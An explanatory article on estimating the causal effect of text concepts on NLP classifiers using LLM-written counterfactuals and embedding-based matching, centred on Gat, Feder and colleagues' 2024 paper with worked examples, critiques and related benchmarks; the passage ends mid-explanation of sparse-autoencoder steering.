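# Amir Feder and coauthors on explaining black-box NLP models with LLM-generated counterfactuals

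## What a causal explanation measures, and Feder's earlier work on it

A text classifier assigns probabilities to labels for a piece of writing, such as the probability that a restaurant review deserves four stars. A causal explanation of the classifier estimates how much one recognisable property of the writing changes those probabilities. Amir Feder is a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and at Google. Judging by Google Research's *Amir Feder* page, much of his work there concerns clinical notes. He was at Columbia University when he and five coauthors wrote *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the 2024 ICLR machine-learning conference about how much a concept in a text causes a model's prediction. "Black-box" means that they used the explained model only through its inputs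 and outputs.

### One review and what might change in it

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) introduces its benchmark with a toy example, the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". The review has a value for each of four concepts, which are properties a person could name and check. Food and ambiance are positive, service is negative, and noise is unmentioned. Readers in the example give the review four stars. Suppose a classifier also predicts four stars, and someone wants to know how the rude waiter affected that prediction.

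Changing the description of the waiter and running the classifier again tests how service affects the prediction. An intervention sets one concept to a new value, regardless of what would normally determine it. Here it changes service from negative to positive and produces "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". If the probability of five stars is 0.4 higher for this sentence than for the original, that increase is the effect of the service change on this prediction.

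The new sentence is only an approximate counterfactual. The true counterfactual is what this diner would have written about the same evening, in the same style, had the waiter been friendly. Nobody can observe that text, and computing it would require the full data-generating process, the whole mechanism by which the meal, the diner's habits and chance produce a review. The quality of the approximation depends on whether the editor left the right things unchanged.

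Which things those are depends on how the concepts are causally related. A causal graph shows this with an arrow from each factor to whatever it influences. In Gat and colleagues' graph for restaurant reviews, an unobserved state of the world (roughly, how the evening went) has arrows to food, service, ambiance and noise. Those four have arrows to the text and the star rating. Another unobserved factor, which includes style, syntax and length, also influences the text, and the text goes into the classifier.

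Well-run restaurants tend to have both good cooks and polite waiters, so reviews that praise the service often praise the food too. This makes food a confounder for service, because it varies with service and also affects the prediction. If we compare the average prediction for good-service reviews with the average for bad-service reviews, the difference will include some of the effect of food. The edited review keeps the lobster excellent in order to hold food fixed.

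Mediators need different handling, and the correct edit depends on which effect we want to measure. If rude service also spoiled the atmosphere, the graph above would need an arrow from service to ambiance, and ambiance would be a mediator that carries part of the effect of service. To measure the total effect, an editor should let the atmosphere improve along with the waiter's manners, but to measure only the direct effect, the editor should hold the atmosphere fixed.

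### Encoded, correlated, and causal

Many explanation methods examine the network's internals instead of changing the text. Probing, for instance, trains a small second model to predict a concept from the network's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information, but the network's prediction may not depend on it. A probe might perfectly detect the praise for the decor in a classifier's vectors even though the classifier would give the same star rating without that praise. Gat and colleagues consider it a common mistake to conclude that a network uses information because it encodes it.

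Correlation between a concept and the output is also an unreliable guide. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) showed this with a small experiment in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. They trained a network to classify images of a single red or green bar as horizontal or vertical. In a biased version of the data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training images, changing a bar from red to green still left the network's prediction unchanged, so the causal effect of colour was zero. Yet TCAV, an established method that measures how sensitive the output is to a concept's direction in the network's internal vectors, gave colour a score of 1.0. TCAV had correctly scored colour at zero on balanced data, so the correlation in the biased data probably caused the error.

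Goyal, Feder, Uri Shalit and Been Kim gave the quantity they wanted a name, the causal concept effect or CaCE. For a concept T that changes from value t to value t′, it is

CaCE(T, t → t′) = E[ f(x) | do(T = t′) ] − E[ f(x) | do(T = t) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output for a text or image x, E is the average over everything the data-generating process could produce, and "do" marks an intervention. Without the "do", the first term would be the average over reviews that happen to report good service, which also tend to report good food.

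The average effect describes a model in general. Abraham and colleagues argued that people more often want to know why a model gave a particular output for an actual input, and they defined an individual version, ICaCE:

ICaCE(x, t → t′) = E[ f(x′) | x, do(T = t′) ] − f(x)

The first term is still an average because the review alone does not determine every unobserved detail of the evening and the writing. In practice, the estimate is the model's output for the approximate counterfactual minus its output for the original. A classifier that predicts one to five stars returns five probabilities, so the effect is a list of five differences.

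The effect is easier to define than to estimate. To estimate it for photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained a generative network, a conditional variational autoencoder, to produce pairs of images from the same random starting values but with different values of the concept. They warned that such a generator can learn the confounding it is supposed to remove, for example by adding cars whenever the user asks for bicycles.

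### CausaLM: changing the representation instead of the text

Text was even harder. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) judged that the text generators of the time could not reliably change one concept and preserve the rest. Their running example was a commentary piece about Donald Trump from CNN's website. Replacing Trump with another politician could also require changes to the topics, the other names and the adjectives.

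So they left the text unchanged and altered its representation, the vectors that a language model computes from the text and passes to a classifier. They used BERT, a widely used language model from Google, and aimed to create a second copy whose vectors would contain no information about the concept under study but would otherwise resemble the original's.

To get there they continued BERT's ordinary training, which consists of guessing hidden words and judging whether two sentences belong together, and added two tasks. The adversarial task concerns the concept whose effect they wanted, and the control task concerns a likely confounder. For the lobster review, the adversarial task could be recognising the quality of the service and the control task recognising the quality of the food. Training then minimises

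loss = hidden-word loss + sentence-pair loss + control loss − λ × adversarial loss

where λ sets the strength of the last term. The minus sign does the work. A small classifier on top of BERT learns to detect the service. Training reverses the sign of the correction that this classifier passes down to BERT, so BERT's vectors shift in whatever way makes detection harder. The control loss keeps its normal sign and holds the information about food in place.

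The effect estimate compares a classifier that uses the original BERT with one that uses the altered copy, on the same unedited texts. For each text, Feder and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, then average these sums over the test set. If the first classifier gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the second gives (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the text contributes 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. Because the differences are absolute, the estimate gives the size of an effect but not its direction.

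Their clearest test concerned adjectives in product and film reviews. They deleted the adjective-rich half of the negative reviews and the adjective-poor half of the positive ones, which raised the correlation between adjectives and positive sentiment to 0.76. They also removed every adjective from the test reviews and measured how far the original classifier's output moved, which gave a reference value of 0.634. CausaLM's estimate was 0.603. A correlational baseline, which subtracts the average prediction for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, gave 0.126. CausaLM's relative error was larger for small effects. In template sentences about people's moods, with no built-in link between race and mood, the true effect of race on the classifier was 0.014 and the estimate was 0.046.

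CausaLM requires another round of language-model training for every new concept. The user also needs access to the representation under the classifier, which rules out models available only through a web service, and a causal graph to choose the control concepts. The method can only remove a concept, not change its value. For the lobster review, it could estimate the effect of removing the information about service, but not the effect of making a rude waiter friendly. Feder and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They also wrote that the field needed a dataset with natural language and precise counterfactuals, because they had had to rely on automatic deletions and templates.

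### CEBaB: people write the counterfactuals

CEBaB, the Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark, was built to meet that need. Feder, Gat and Roi Reichart, the senior author of the 2024 paper, helped create it. Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants. They asked crowdworkers to edit each review to meet a goal, such as making the comments on the food negative or removing any opinion of the service, while keeping everything else constant. The edits expanded the collection to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each text as positive, negative or unknown on food, service, ambiance and noise, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars.

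The majority label matched the goal for 99% of the edits, and 88% of the texts had a majority star rating. In 176 cases, two edits of the same review had the same goal, and their majority ratings mostly differed by at most one star. Still, the edits are approximate counterfactuals, and some are poor ones. A random sample in the paper includes the pair "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!". The benchmark counts this as ambiance going from negative to unknown, but the edit reversed the diner's whole verdict, and the rating rose from one star to five.

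With such pairs, anyone can run a classifier on both texts and subtract one prediction from the other. For a BERT classifier, changing the food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by an average of 1.90 stars, close to the 1.84-star rise in human ratings. The same change to service raised the predicted rating by 1.42 stars and human ratings by 0.98. Abraham and colleagues call these results well aligned, though the classifier seems to have given service more weight than the human raters did. A causal explanation of the model should reproduce the 1.42, because it is supposed to describe the model's behaviour.

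To score an explanation method, they measure the distance between its estimated effect and the reference effect from the human edit for each pair, then average over all pairs. They use three distances. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two vectors of differences, so it reflects errors in both direction and size. The cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it depends only on direction. The norm difference compares only their lengths. Lower is better for all three.

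Suppose a classifier gives the lobster review probabilities of 0.2 for negative, 0.3 for neutral and 0.5 for positive. A person rewrites the review to call the lobster terrible, and the output becomes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A language model attempts the same edit, and the output for its version is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The reference effect, from the person's edit, is (0.4, 0, −0.4), and the estimate, from the model's edit, is (0.3, 0, −0.3). The L2 distance between them is the square root of 0.1² + 0² + 0.1², about 0.14. The cosine distance is 0, because the two vectors point the same way. Their lengths are about 0.57 and 0.42, so the norm difference is also about 0.14. The estimate has the right direction but is too small. An estimate of (−0.4, 0, 0.4) would have a norm difference of 0 but a cosine distance of 2, because it points the opposite way.

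### A simple baseline does well

Abraham and colleagues tested six established methods against a baseline they called Approx. To estimate how a friendly waiter would change the classifier's output for the lobster review, Approx randomly picks another original review with good food, good ambiance, good service and no mention of noise, and takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two reviews. This is matching in its simplest form, and the chosen review may differ in other ways, such as being about pizza instead of lobster.

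The table gives the errors for a BERT classifier with five star classes. CONEXP is the correlational baseline from the CausaLM experiments. S-Learner fits a simple regression from the four concept labels to the classifier's output and then changes one label. INLP removes a concept from the internal vectors by repeated linear projection, and ConceptSHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the concepts. The last row gives the difference between two random sets of probabilities.

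| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Approx beats most of the other methods despite having no theory of the model, which is a poor result for them. However, S-Learner has a lower L2 error, and INLP is marginally better on cosine. On another explained model, GPT-2, S-Learner equals or beats Approx on all three distances. Gat and colleagues later somewhat overstated the finding, summarising it as Approx outperforming every other method tested, and left those methods out of their own comparison for that reason.

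CausaLM does worse than Approx on every distance here, and on the size of effects it does no better than random. This is partly because Approx and S-Learner receive the new value of the concept and predicted labels for all four concepts, while CausaLM receives neither. Many of the test pairs also switch a concept from negative to positive, a change CausaLM cannot represent. It did well on adjectives in a task where removal was exactly the right intervention.

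None of the methods in this comparison used CEBaB's edited reviews for training. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used them to train a copy of the explained classifier to reproduce its outputs for both original and edited texts. For BERT, this cut the L2 error from 0.74, the best earlier result, to 0.45. However, the method requires training a new explainer for each model.

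In the same experiments, Wu and colleagues also tested a method that needed no training. They showed GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, some examples of reviews with their counterfactuals, had it rewrite a new review, and ran the classifier on the result. The estimates were generally only slightly worse than those of the best proxy model when the examples were human edits, but the gap was much wider when they were merely matched reviews. They thought the delay and cost of querying GPT-3 might rule it out for some uses, and suggested it could instead help people write counterfactual data.

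## Rewriting a text with a language model, and when the result is faithful

Wu and colleagues had tried rewriting with GPT-3 as a side experiment. Gat and colleagues made rewriting their main method and used a causal graph to decide what to ask for in the prompt.

### From a causal graph to a prompt

Suppose we want to estimate the effect of making the rude waiter in the lobster review friendly. We first choose which concepts to hold fixed. Gat and colleagues do this with the back-door criterion, a standard rule in causal inference. The fixed concepts must block every route through the graph that begins with an arrow pointing into the concept we are changing, and that concept must not influence any of them. One such route runs from service back to the state of the world, then forward through food to the text. Holding food fixed blocks it, and holding ambiance and noise fixed blocks the two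 similar routes.

The star rating can't be on the list of things to hold fixed, because service influences it. If we asked for a friendly waiter and the same four stars, the language model might have to make something else in the review worse, and the estimate would then combine the effects of both changes.

The prompt then gives the language model the review, asks it to change service from negative to positive, and asks it to keep food, ambiance and noise as they are. It can also name concepts that may change as a consequence. The effect estimate is again the explained model's output for the rewrite minus its output for the original, now averaged over K rewrites:

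estimate = (1/K) × Σ [ f(x̃ᵢ) − f(x) ]

Here x is the original and x̃ᵢ is the i-th rewrite. If the classifier gives five stars a probability of 0.10 for the original and 0.45, 0.55 and 0.50 for three rewrites, the estimate is 0.40. To estimate the average effect over a dataset, we repeat this procedure for every text. The language model rewrites a review with a friendly waiter to make the waiter rude, and it writes both a friendly and a rude version of a review that does not mention the service.

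Gat and colleagues tried three ways of writing the new texts. They prompted ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) with an instruction alone, and with an instruction plus three human edits as examples. They also trained T5, a much smaller language model, on CEBaB's human edits. The prompts with examples need only 12 human edits to cover all four concepts. None of the three methods needs information about the model being explained, so one set of rewrites can be used to explain any number of classifiers.

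That separates the method from another kind of counterfactual explanation, which Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define as the smallest edit that changes the prediction. To write one, a language model has to work out what the classifier responds to. Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, found that language models tend to rely on their knowledge of the world instead. They trained a film-review classifier on reversed labels, so that it usually classified good reviews as bad. Even with a list of the words that mattered most to the classifier, GPT-4o-mini flipped only 38% of this classifier's predictions, compared with 97% of an accurate classifier's. When several candidates were generated and checked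 against the classifier, the figures were 79% and 99%. The two classifiers were also of different types, which may explain part of the gap. Gat and colleagues' method does not require the language model to guess what the classifier responds to. If a friendlier waiter lowers the reversed classifier's rating, the subtraction correctly gives a negative effect.

### Direct and total effects of a cough

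Gat and colleagues show how a mediator affects the prompt using the example of a patient who writes to an online doctor. The doctor uses a classifier to estimate which diseases are likely. The patient describes a severe, persistent cough, a sore throat, and a dulled sense of taste. In their graph, one disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, while the sore throat can be caused by a second disease or by a bad cough. Loss of taste is therefore a confounder for the effect of the cough on the diagnosis, and the sore throat is a mediator.

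To estimate the direct effect, Feder and his coauthors asked GPT-4 to make the cough weaker and leave the other two symptoms unchanged. In the two rewrites they show, GPT-4 changed only the description of the cough and repeated the rest word for word.

To estimate the total effect, Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to keep only the loss of taste fixed and told it that a cough could affect the sore throat. One rewrite reduced the sore throat to a slight soreness with little pain. The other kept the painful swallowing but added that it was not severe. They consider both possible, because a milder cough may or may not ease a patient's throat.

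The proportion of rewrites with each outcome still matters. Suppose the throat would improve in three out of ten such patients, but GPT-4 describes it as improved in six out of ten rewrites. The average would then give too much weight to the patients who improve, however many rewrites we collect. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may get this probability wrong and suggest reweighting the rewrites, but that would require knowing the right probability. *LIBERTy* (2026), a later benchmark, avoids having to guess the probability by using structural counterfactuals, which pass the changed concept through a specified causal model.

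### Where the graph comes from

The method needs a causal graph from which the effect is identifiable, meaning that the graph and the observable data together determine the effect. An effect can be identifiable even when one of the causes is unobserved. In the restaurant graph, the state of the world is unobserved, but it affects the text only through concepts that we can hold fixed. If some unrecorded factor directly influenced both the service and the text, holding recorded concepts fixed would not remove the confounding. Gat and colleagues consider only graphs that make the effect identifiable and point out that any causal method has this limitation unless it makes further assumptions.

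They expected that a domain expert would usually draw the graph, and that the work would gradually become more automatic. Two of them, Calderon and Reichart, have since worked on automating it. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) have the language model being explained propose concepts that distinguish the classes it predicts, then label each text for those concepts. The model then rewrites the texts in chains, changing one concept at a time. They keep a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and at most one or two others did. A causal-discovery algorithm then infers the graph's arrows from the data.

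This produces a graph whose arrows run from the text to the concepts the model detects, and from those concepts to the prediction. The 2024 method instead needs arrows from the concepts to the text, because it relies on the causal process that produced the text. A graph of a model's inference cannot show, for example, whether coughing causes sore throats in patients.

Even as a description of the model, the graph is hard to verify because the true graph is unknown. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested whether the concepts with arrows into a node predicted it better than other sets of concepts did. For Gemini 2 Flash's disease diagnoses, those concepts had 67% accuracy, compared with an average of 61% for the other sets. But the same model labels the concepts, writes the counterfactuals and judges whether they succeeded, so its mistakes can affect the graph.

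### A ranking test for explanations

An explanation can be useful without getting the size of every effect right. Someone checking a hiring model might mainly want to know whether gender matters more than experience. Gat and colleagues turned this into a formal requirement called order-faithfulness. Let S(C) be the score that an explanation method gives to a concept change C. The method is order-faithful if, for two changes C₁ and C₂,

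E[S(C₁)] > E[S(C₂)] if and only if CaCE(C₁) > CaCE(C₂)

where E is the average over datasets drawn from the same data-generating process. The scores need not be accurate or even proportional to the effects, as long as their order is right. The order takes account of signs, so a change that lowers the output by 0.5 ranks below one that raises it by 0.1. The proof also assumes that the explained model returns a single number, such as the probability of five stars.

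Gat and colleagues regard order-faithfulness as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful for every data-generating process. Methods that use only observed data lack this guarantee, because any process can be slightly modified so that they fail for some explained model.

The first half follows quickly from how the paper defines an approximate counterfactual. If x* is the true counterfactual and x̃ is the rewrite, the definition requires that

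f(x̃) = f(x*) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

The rewrite may therefore push the prediction too high or too low, as long as these errors average to zero. Over many texts, the mean prediction for the rewrites then equals the mean prediction under the intervention. Subtracting the mean prediction for the concept's old value gives the average effect. A method that gets every average effect right in expectation also ranks the effects correctly.

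The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption, and the theorem does not show that a language model's rewrites satisfy it. Suppose the true effects of service and food are 0.30 and 0.20, and the rewrites understate only the effect of service, by 0.15 on average. The expected estimates are then 0.15 and 0.20, which are in the wrong order. The ranking would still be correct if the rewrites understated both effects by the same amount, but there is no general reason to expect that.

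Averaging more rewrites does not help, because it reduces variance but not bias. In this example, it makes us less likely to order the concepts correctly. Suppose single estimates are independent and normally distributed around their means, with a standard deviation of 0.20. With one rewrite per concept, we would get the correct order about 43% of the time, by luck. With the average of 100 rewrites per concept, we would get it about 4% of the time. Gat and colleagues correctly say that top-K averaging helps by reducing the variance of the error. They also warn that a single rewrite "might lead to a biased causal effect estimation", but averaging can correct for an unlucky draw but not for a consistent bias.

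### Random errors and consistent ones

Some errors probably average out. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the language model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased a sentence, the answer changed 14.1% of the time. Most of the apparent sensitivity to gender could therefore be sensitivity to any change in wording. If such shifts are equally likely in either direction, they cancel in a signed average such as CaCE, but not in a count of changed answers, and they can badly distort the estimate for a single text. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words. When they applied this check to an earlier study of medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect.

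Consistent side effects are harder to deal with. In a set of tweets by Gat and colleagues, GPT-4 rewrote a teenage girl's tweet so that it sounded like a farmer's. The new version mentions being "out in the fields", as intended, but the opening "OMG, like" became "Gosh", which sounds less like a teenager. If GPT-4 often makes the writer sound older in such rewrites, the estimated effect of being a farmer will include part of the effect of age.

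Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed a correction for imperfect rewrites while studying reward models, which score a language model's answers and help to train it. They note that Gat and colleagues have no such correction. Their method rewrites each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and compares the two rewrites with each other, not with the original. Any change that the language model makes every time it rewrites then appears in both and cancels out.

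Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did. GPT-4o, their rewriter, tends to correct typos without being asked. One such review began "It wsa great" and received a reward of −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also fixed the typos and raised the reward to −5.6. The usual comparison, between the original and this rewrite, gives the initial vowel an effect of −2.0. A second rewrite restored the vowel, beginning "It was great", and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives a corrected effect of 0. Over the whole dataset, the bias of the single-rewrite method grew as they added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

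They also prove that the method gives unbiased average effects under two assumptions. The unintended changes must have the same distribution whichever way the language model changes the attribute, and they must add to the reward without interacting with the attribute. Typo correction plausibly satisfies the first assumption. Changes of tone may not, because making a waiter friendlier could make the whole review more positive, while making him ruder could make it more negative. Rewriting twice also cannot help if the language model changes the intended concept too little. If it makes the waiter merely polite when told to make him friendly, the estimate will be too small even if both rewrites are free of side effects. In the example with effects of 0.30 and 0.20, the method could recover the missing 0.15 only if that error came from a side effect common to both directions.

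### A hidden variable that reverses the order

The second half of the theorem concerns non-causal explanation methods, which never intervene. The paper defines such a method as any function of the observed texts, the model's outputs for them, and the values of the concept. The proof constructs a case in which such a method must fail.

Start with a model f for which the method ranks service above food, correctly, with effects of 0.30 and 0.20. Let d be the difference, 0.10. Now add a hidden variable H that determines the service. H is 0 whenever the service is negative, 1 whenever it is positive, and 2 otherwise, with probabilities that leave the observed frequencies unchanged. The appendix then defines a new explained model:

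f′ = f − 2d × [service is negative] + 2d × [H = 0]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not. In the observed data, the two conditions are either both true or both false, so the added terms cancel and f′ gives the same output as f. A non-causal method therefore receives identical data and must produce the same ranking as before. An intervention on service changes the service but not H, so the terms no longer cancel and the effect of service changes by 2d. The effect of food stays at 0.20 because changing the food affects neither bracket.

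The printed signs appear to be the wrong way round. By the paper's own definition, the effect is the output with the new value minus the output with the old one. Changing the service from negative to positive turns the first bracket from 1 to 0, which removes a penalty of 2d and raises the effect to 0.50. Service still ranks above food. The proof needs the effect to fall by 2d, and swapping the two signs achieves this:

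f′ = f + 2d × [service is negative] − 2d × [H = 0]

The outputs on observed data are still identical, but the true effect of service is now 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, which is below the effect of food. The method's ranking has not changed, so it is now wrong. The rest of the argument is valid, and the theorem still holds despite the error.

A more substantive objection is that f′ has direct access to H. An ordinary text classifier takes only the text as input, so it could not respond to a hidden variable that did not affect the text. Gat and colleagues say they give f′ this access to keep the notation simple. They suggest that in practice H might control some modification of the text before it reaches the model, and a non-causal method would still have only the observed texts and outputs. That is enough to prove that observed data cannot guarantee the right order in every case, but it does not show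 how often correlational methods get the order wrong for real classifiers. Experiments like the one with coloured bars are better evidence on that.

The definition of a non-causal method also seems to include matching, the paper's cheaper alternative to rewriting. In the constructed case, an existing review with a friendly waiter has its own value of H, so matching gives the same estimate for f and f′ and ranks the effects wrongly for f′. The paper nonetheless counts matched texts as approximate counterfactuals, whose errors by definition average to zero. Here they do not, because every match from negative to positive service is off by 2d. The guarantee in the first half of the theorem therefore applies to matching only if the matched texts agree with the originals on everything else that affects the prediction, or if their differences cancel out on average.

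## Finding a similar text instead of writing one

Matching uses a text that somebody has already written. To estimate how a friendly waiter would change the prediction for the lobster review, Gat and colleagues search a stored collection for a review that praises the service and otherwise resembles the original. They match texts because running a large language model for every explanation is slow and expensive, and some users cannot send private texts to an outside company.

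### The search

An encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, first gives every review a vector. The search then discards every review that does not have the new concept value, which here is positive service. From the rest it picks the review whose vector is most similar to the original's:

match(x) = the text z in D(T = t′) with the highest s(φ(x), φ(z))

Here φ(x) is the vector for text x, and D(T = t′) is the set of candidates with the new concept value. The similarity s is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If three reviews with good service have similarities of 0.82, 0.74 and 0.31 to the lobster review, the first is the match and replaces the rewrite in the effect estimate. Top-K averaging uses the K most similar reviews instead of one.

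The vector search needs a service label for each candidate review, but no labels for food, ambiance or noise. The Approx baseline needs all four labels and gives no estimate if no review has the right combination of values. In that case, the vector search still returns the nearest review, although it may be a poor match.

Vectors can also capture properties that the labels leave out. Suppose the classifier has learned that long reviews tend to be negative. In the restaurant graph, length is independent of service, so differences in length between the originals and their matches should cancel out over a very large dataset. Gat and colleagues point out that these differences may not cancel out in a small dataset, and an estimate of an individual effect should hold length and style fixed in any case.

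An ordinary encoder does little to identify which similarities matter. It might rank another lobster review that complains about the decor above a pizza review that praises it, even though the pizza review is the better match for studying service. So Gat and colleagues retrain the encoder once for each concept they want to explain.

### Training the vectors

Training uses four sets of texts for each review. The table shows an example from each set for the lobster review when the service is changed to positive.

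| Set | Example | Food | Service | Noise | Ambiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactuals | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter" | positive | positive | unknown | positive |
| Valid matches | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service" | positive | positive | unknown | positive |
| Wrong edits | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter" | positive | negative | unknown | unknown |
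| Invalid matches | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food" | negative | unknown | negative | negative |

A wrong edit changes a concept other than the one under study. Here the edit removed the mention of the decor and kept the waiter. The paper's table lists the service as positive, which must be a mistake because the waiter is still rude.

To build the sets, Gat and colleagues split 1,463 original CEBaB reviews in half, using one half as the candidate set and the other to train four concept predictors. These are small classifiers that each label a review as positive, negative or unknown on one concept. The predicted labels determine which reviews are valid matches. A valid match must agree with the original on every concept that the back-door criterion requires holding fixed.

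ChatGPT wrote the wrong edits and up to ten counterfactuals per review. Some of the counterfactuals were faulty, so the researchers ran the concept predictors on them too. If a rewrite was meant to change only the service but the predictors indicated that the food had also changed, the researchers removed it from the counterfactuals. Simple rules caught empty answers and refusals. After this stage, a user who wants an explanation needs only the encoder and the stored reviews, not ChatGPT.

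The encoder then learns from comparisons between the sets. For an original x, a set P that should be close to it and a set N that should be further away, the contrastive loss is

L(x, P, N) = −log [ Σ exp(s(x, p)/τ) / ( Σ exp(s(x, p)/τ) + Σ exp(s(x, n)/τ) ) ]

The sums run over the texts p in P and n in N, s(x, p) is the similarity between the vectors of x and p, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. The loss is low when the texts in P are more similar to the original than those in N. In each training step, Gat and colleagues draw one text from each set, which simplifies the formula to log(1 + exp((s(x, n) − s(x, p))/τ)). If p has a similarity of 0.8 and n has 0.6, the loss is 0.13. If we swap the two similarities, the loss rises to 2.13.

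Four sets make six pairs, and the full objective adds up one such loss for each pair. Three of the losses reward the encoder for placing the generated counterfactual closer to the original than the valid match, the wrong edit and the invalid match. Two more place the valid match ahead of the wrong edit and the invalid match, and the last places the wrong edit ahead of the invalid match. Together they favour the order

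generated counterfactual > valid match > wrong edit > invalid match

A wrong edit ranks above an invalid match because it usually keeps the original's style and most of its content. The preprint's formula includes the comparison of valid matches with wrong edits twice and omits the one between valid and invalid matches. This is probably a misprint, because Gat and colleagues write that dropping any one set removes three terms, which is true only if each pair appears once. The omission wouldn't change the order anyway, since an encoder that ranks valid matches above wrong edits, and wrong edits above invalid matches, also ranks valid matches above invalid ones.

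Training does not involve the model being explained. Gat and colleagues chose the final version of each encoder by its contrastive loss on held-out reviews rather than by the accuracy of its explanations, because measuring that accuracy would have required a particular classifier's predictions.

### Which parts of the training matter

The trained encoder produces the intended order on average. Within the candidate set, the first match gave the most accurate effect estimates, and the error rose steadily for matches further down the list.

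Gat and colleagues removed parts of the training one at a time to find out what each contributes. They tested every variant with three candidate sets: the original reviews alone, the original reviews plus CEBaB's human-written counterfactuals, and the original reviews plus wrong edits by ChatGPT. The table gives the L2 error, averaged over five explained models and 24 concept changes.

| Training | Original reviews | With human counterfactuals | With wrong edits |
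|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa as the encoder | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| No filtering of faulty rewrites | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Concept labels from ChatGPT | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| No generated counterfactuals | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| No valid matches | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| No wrong edits | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| No invalid matches | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| No valid or invalid matches | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
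| No generated text of any kind | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

With the original reviews, the variants are practically tied, but they differ in the other two columns. An encoder trained without wrong edits learns to place anything that resembles an edited version of the original close to it. This works very well when the edits in the candidate set are correct (an error of 0.06) and very badly when they are not (0.83). The full method gives up some accuracy in the first case (0.13) to do better in the second (0.70). An error of 0 would mean that the search always found the human counterfactual, so even the full method sometimes misses it.

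Leaving out the filtering has a similar but weaker effect. Some of the "counterfactuals" in training are then wrong edits, and the encoder learns to rank texts like these above valid matches.

Both added candidate sets are artificial, though. Someone who already had the human counterfactual would not need to search for a substitute. The wrong edits are also a strange addition. An edit that only removed the decor from the lobster review would still describe a rude waiter, so the filter for positive service should exclude it. The edits that caused trouble presumably changed something else along with the service, or had the wrong service label. A collection of ordinary reviews would contain few texts of either kind.

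That makes the first column the most relevant to ordinary use, and there the language model seems to add little. Training without generated text gives an error of 0.66, against 0.65 for the full method. The same encoder without retraining has an average error of about 0.76, so retraining clearly helps, but human-written reviews and their concept labels seem to provide nearly all of the benefit. In their appendix, Gat and colleagues call generated counterfactuals vital to the training because they teach the encoder to match style as well as concepts. The ablation does not support this for the original candidates. They note that this set is small, and a larger one might contain enough close matches for style to matter, but they did not test one.

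When ChatGPT labelled the concepts in the training reviews without seeing any examples, the errors were as low as with human labels or slightly lower. Gat and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT supplied some labels that were missing because the human annotators had disagreed. A user could therefore probably train the encoder without paying for human annotation. The candidates still need labels for the concept under study, but the researchers expect that a language model could provide those too.

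### When the vector reveals the treatment

The training pulls the lobster review towards its friendly-waiter counterfactual, which encourages vectors that contain little about the service but a lot about everything else. Feder later co-wrote a paper on a related problem, in which ordinary vectors contain too much. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a feature of a text affects an outcome such as readers' responses. It does not test the 2024 method, use matching or rewriting prompts, or measure how accurately a classifier is explained.

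One of their examples concerns public comments at city council meetings in California. A social scientist might want to know which features of a comment make it seem uncivil, and could ask people to rate texts that differ in one such feature. To produce the texts, Feldman and colleagues steer a language model while it writes. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down the model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. If a is the vector of activity at some layer and w is the direction of the chosen feature, they replace a with

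a′ = a + α‖a‖w

where ‖a‖ is the length of a and α is the strength of the steering.

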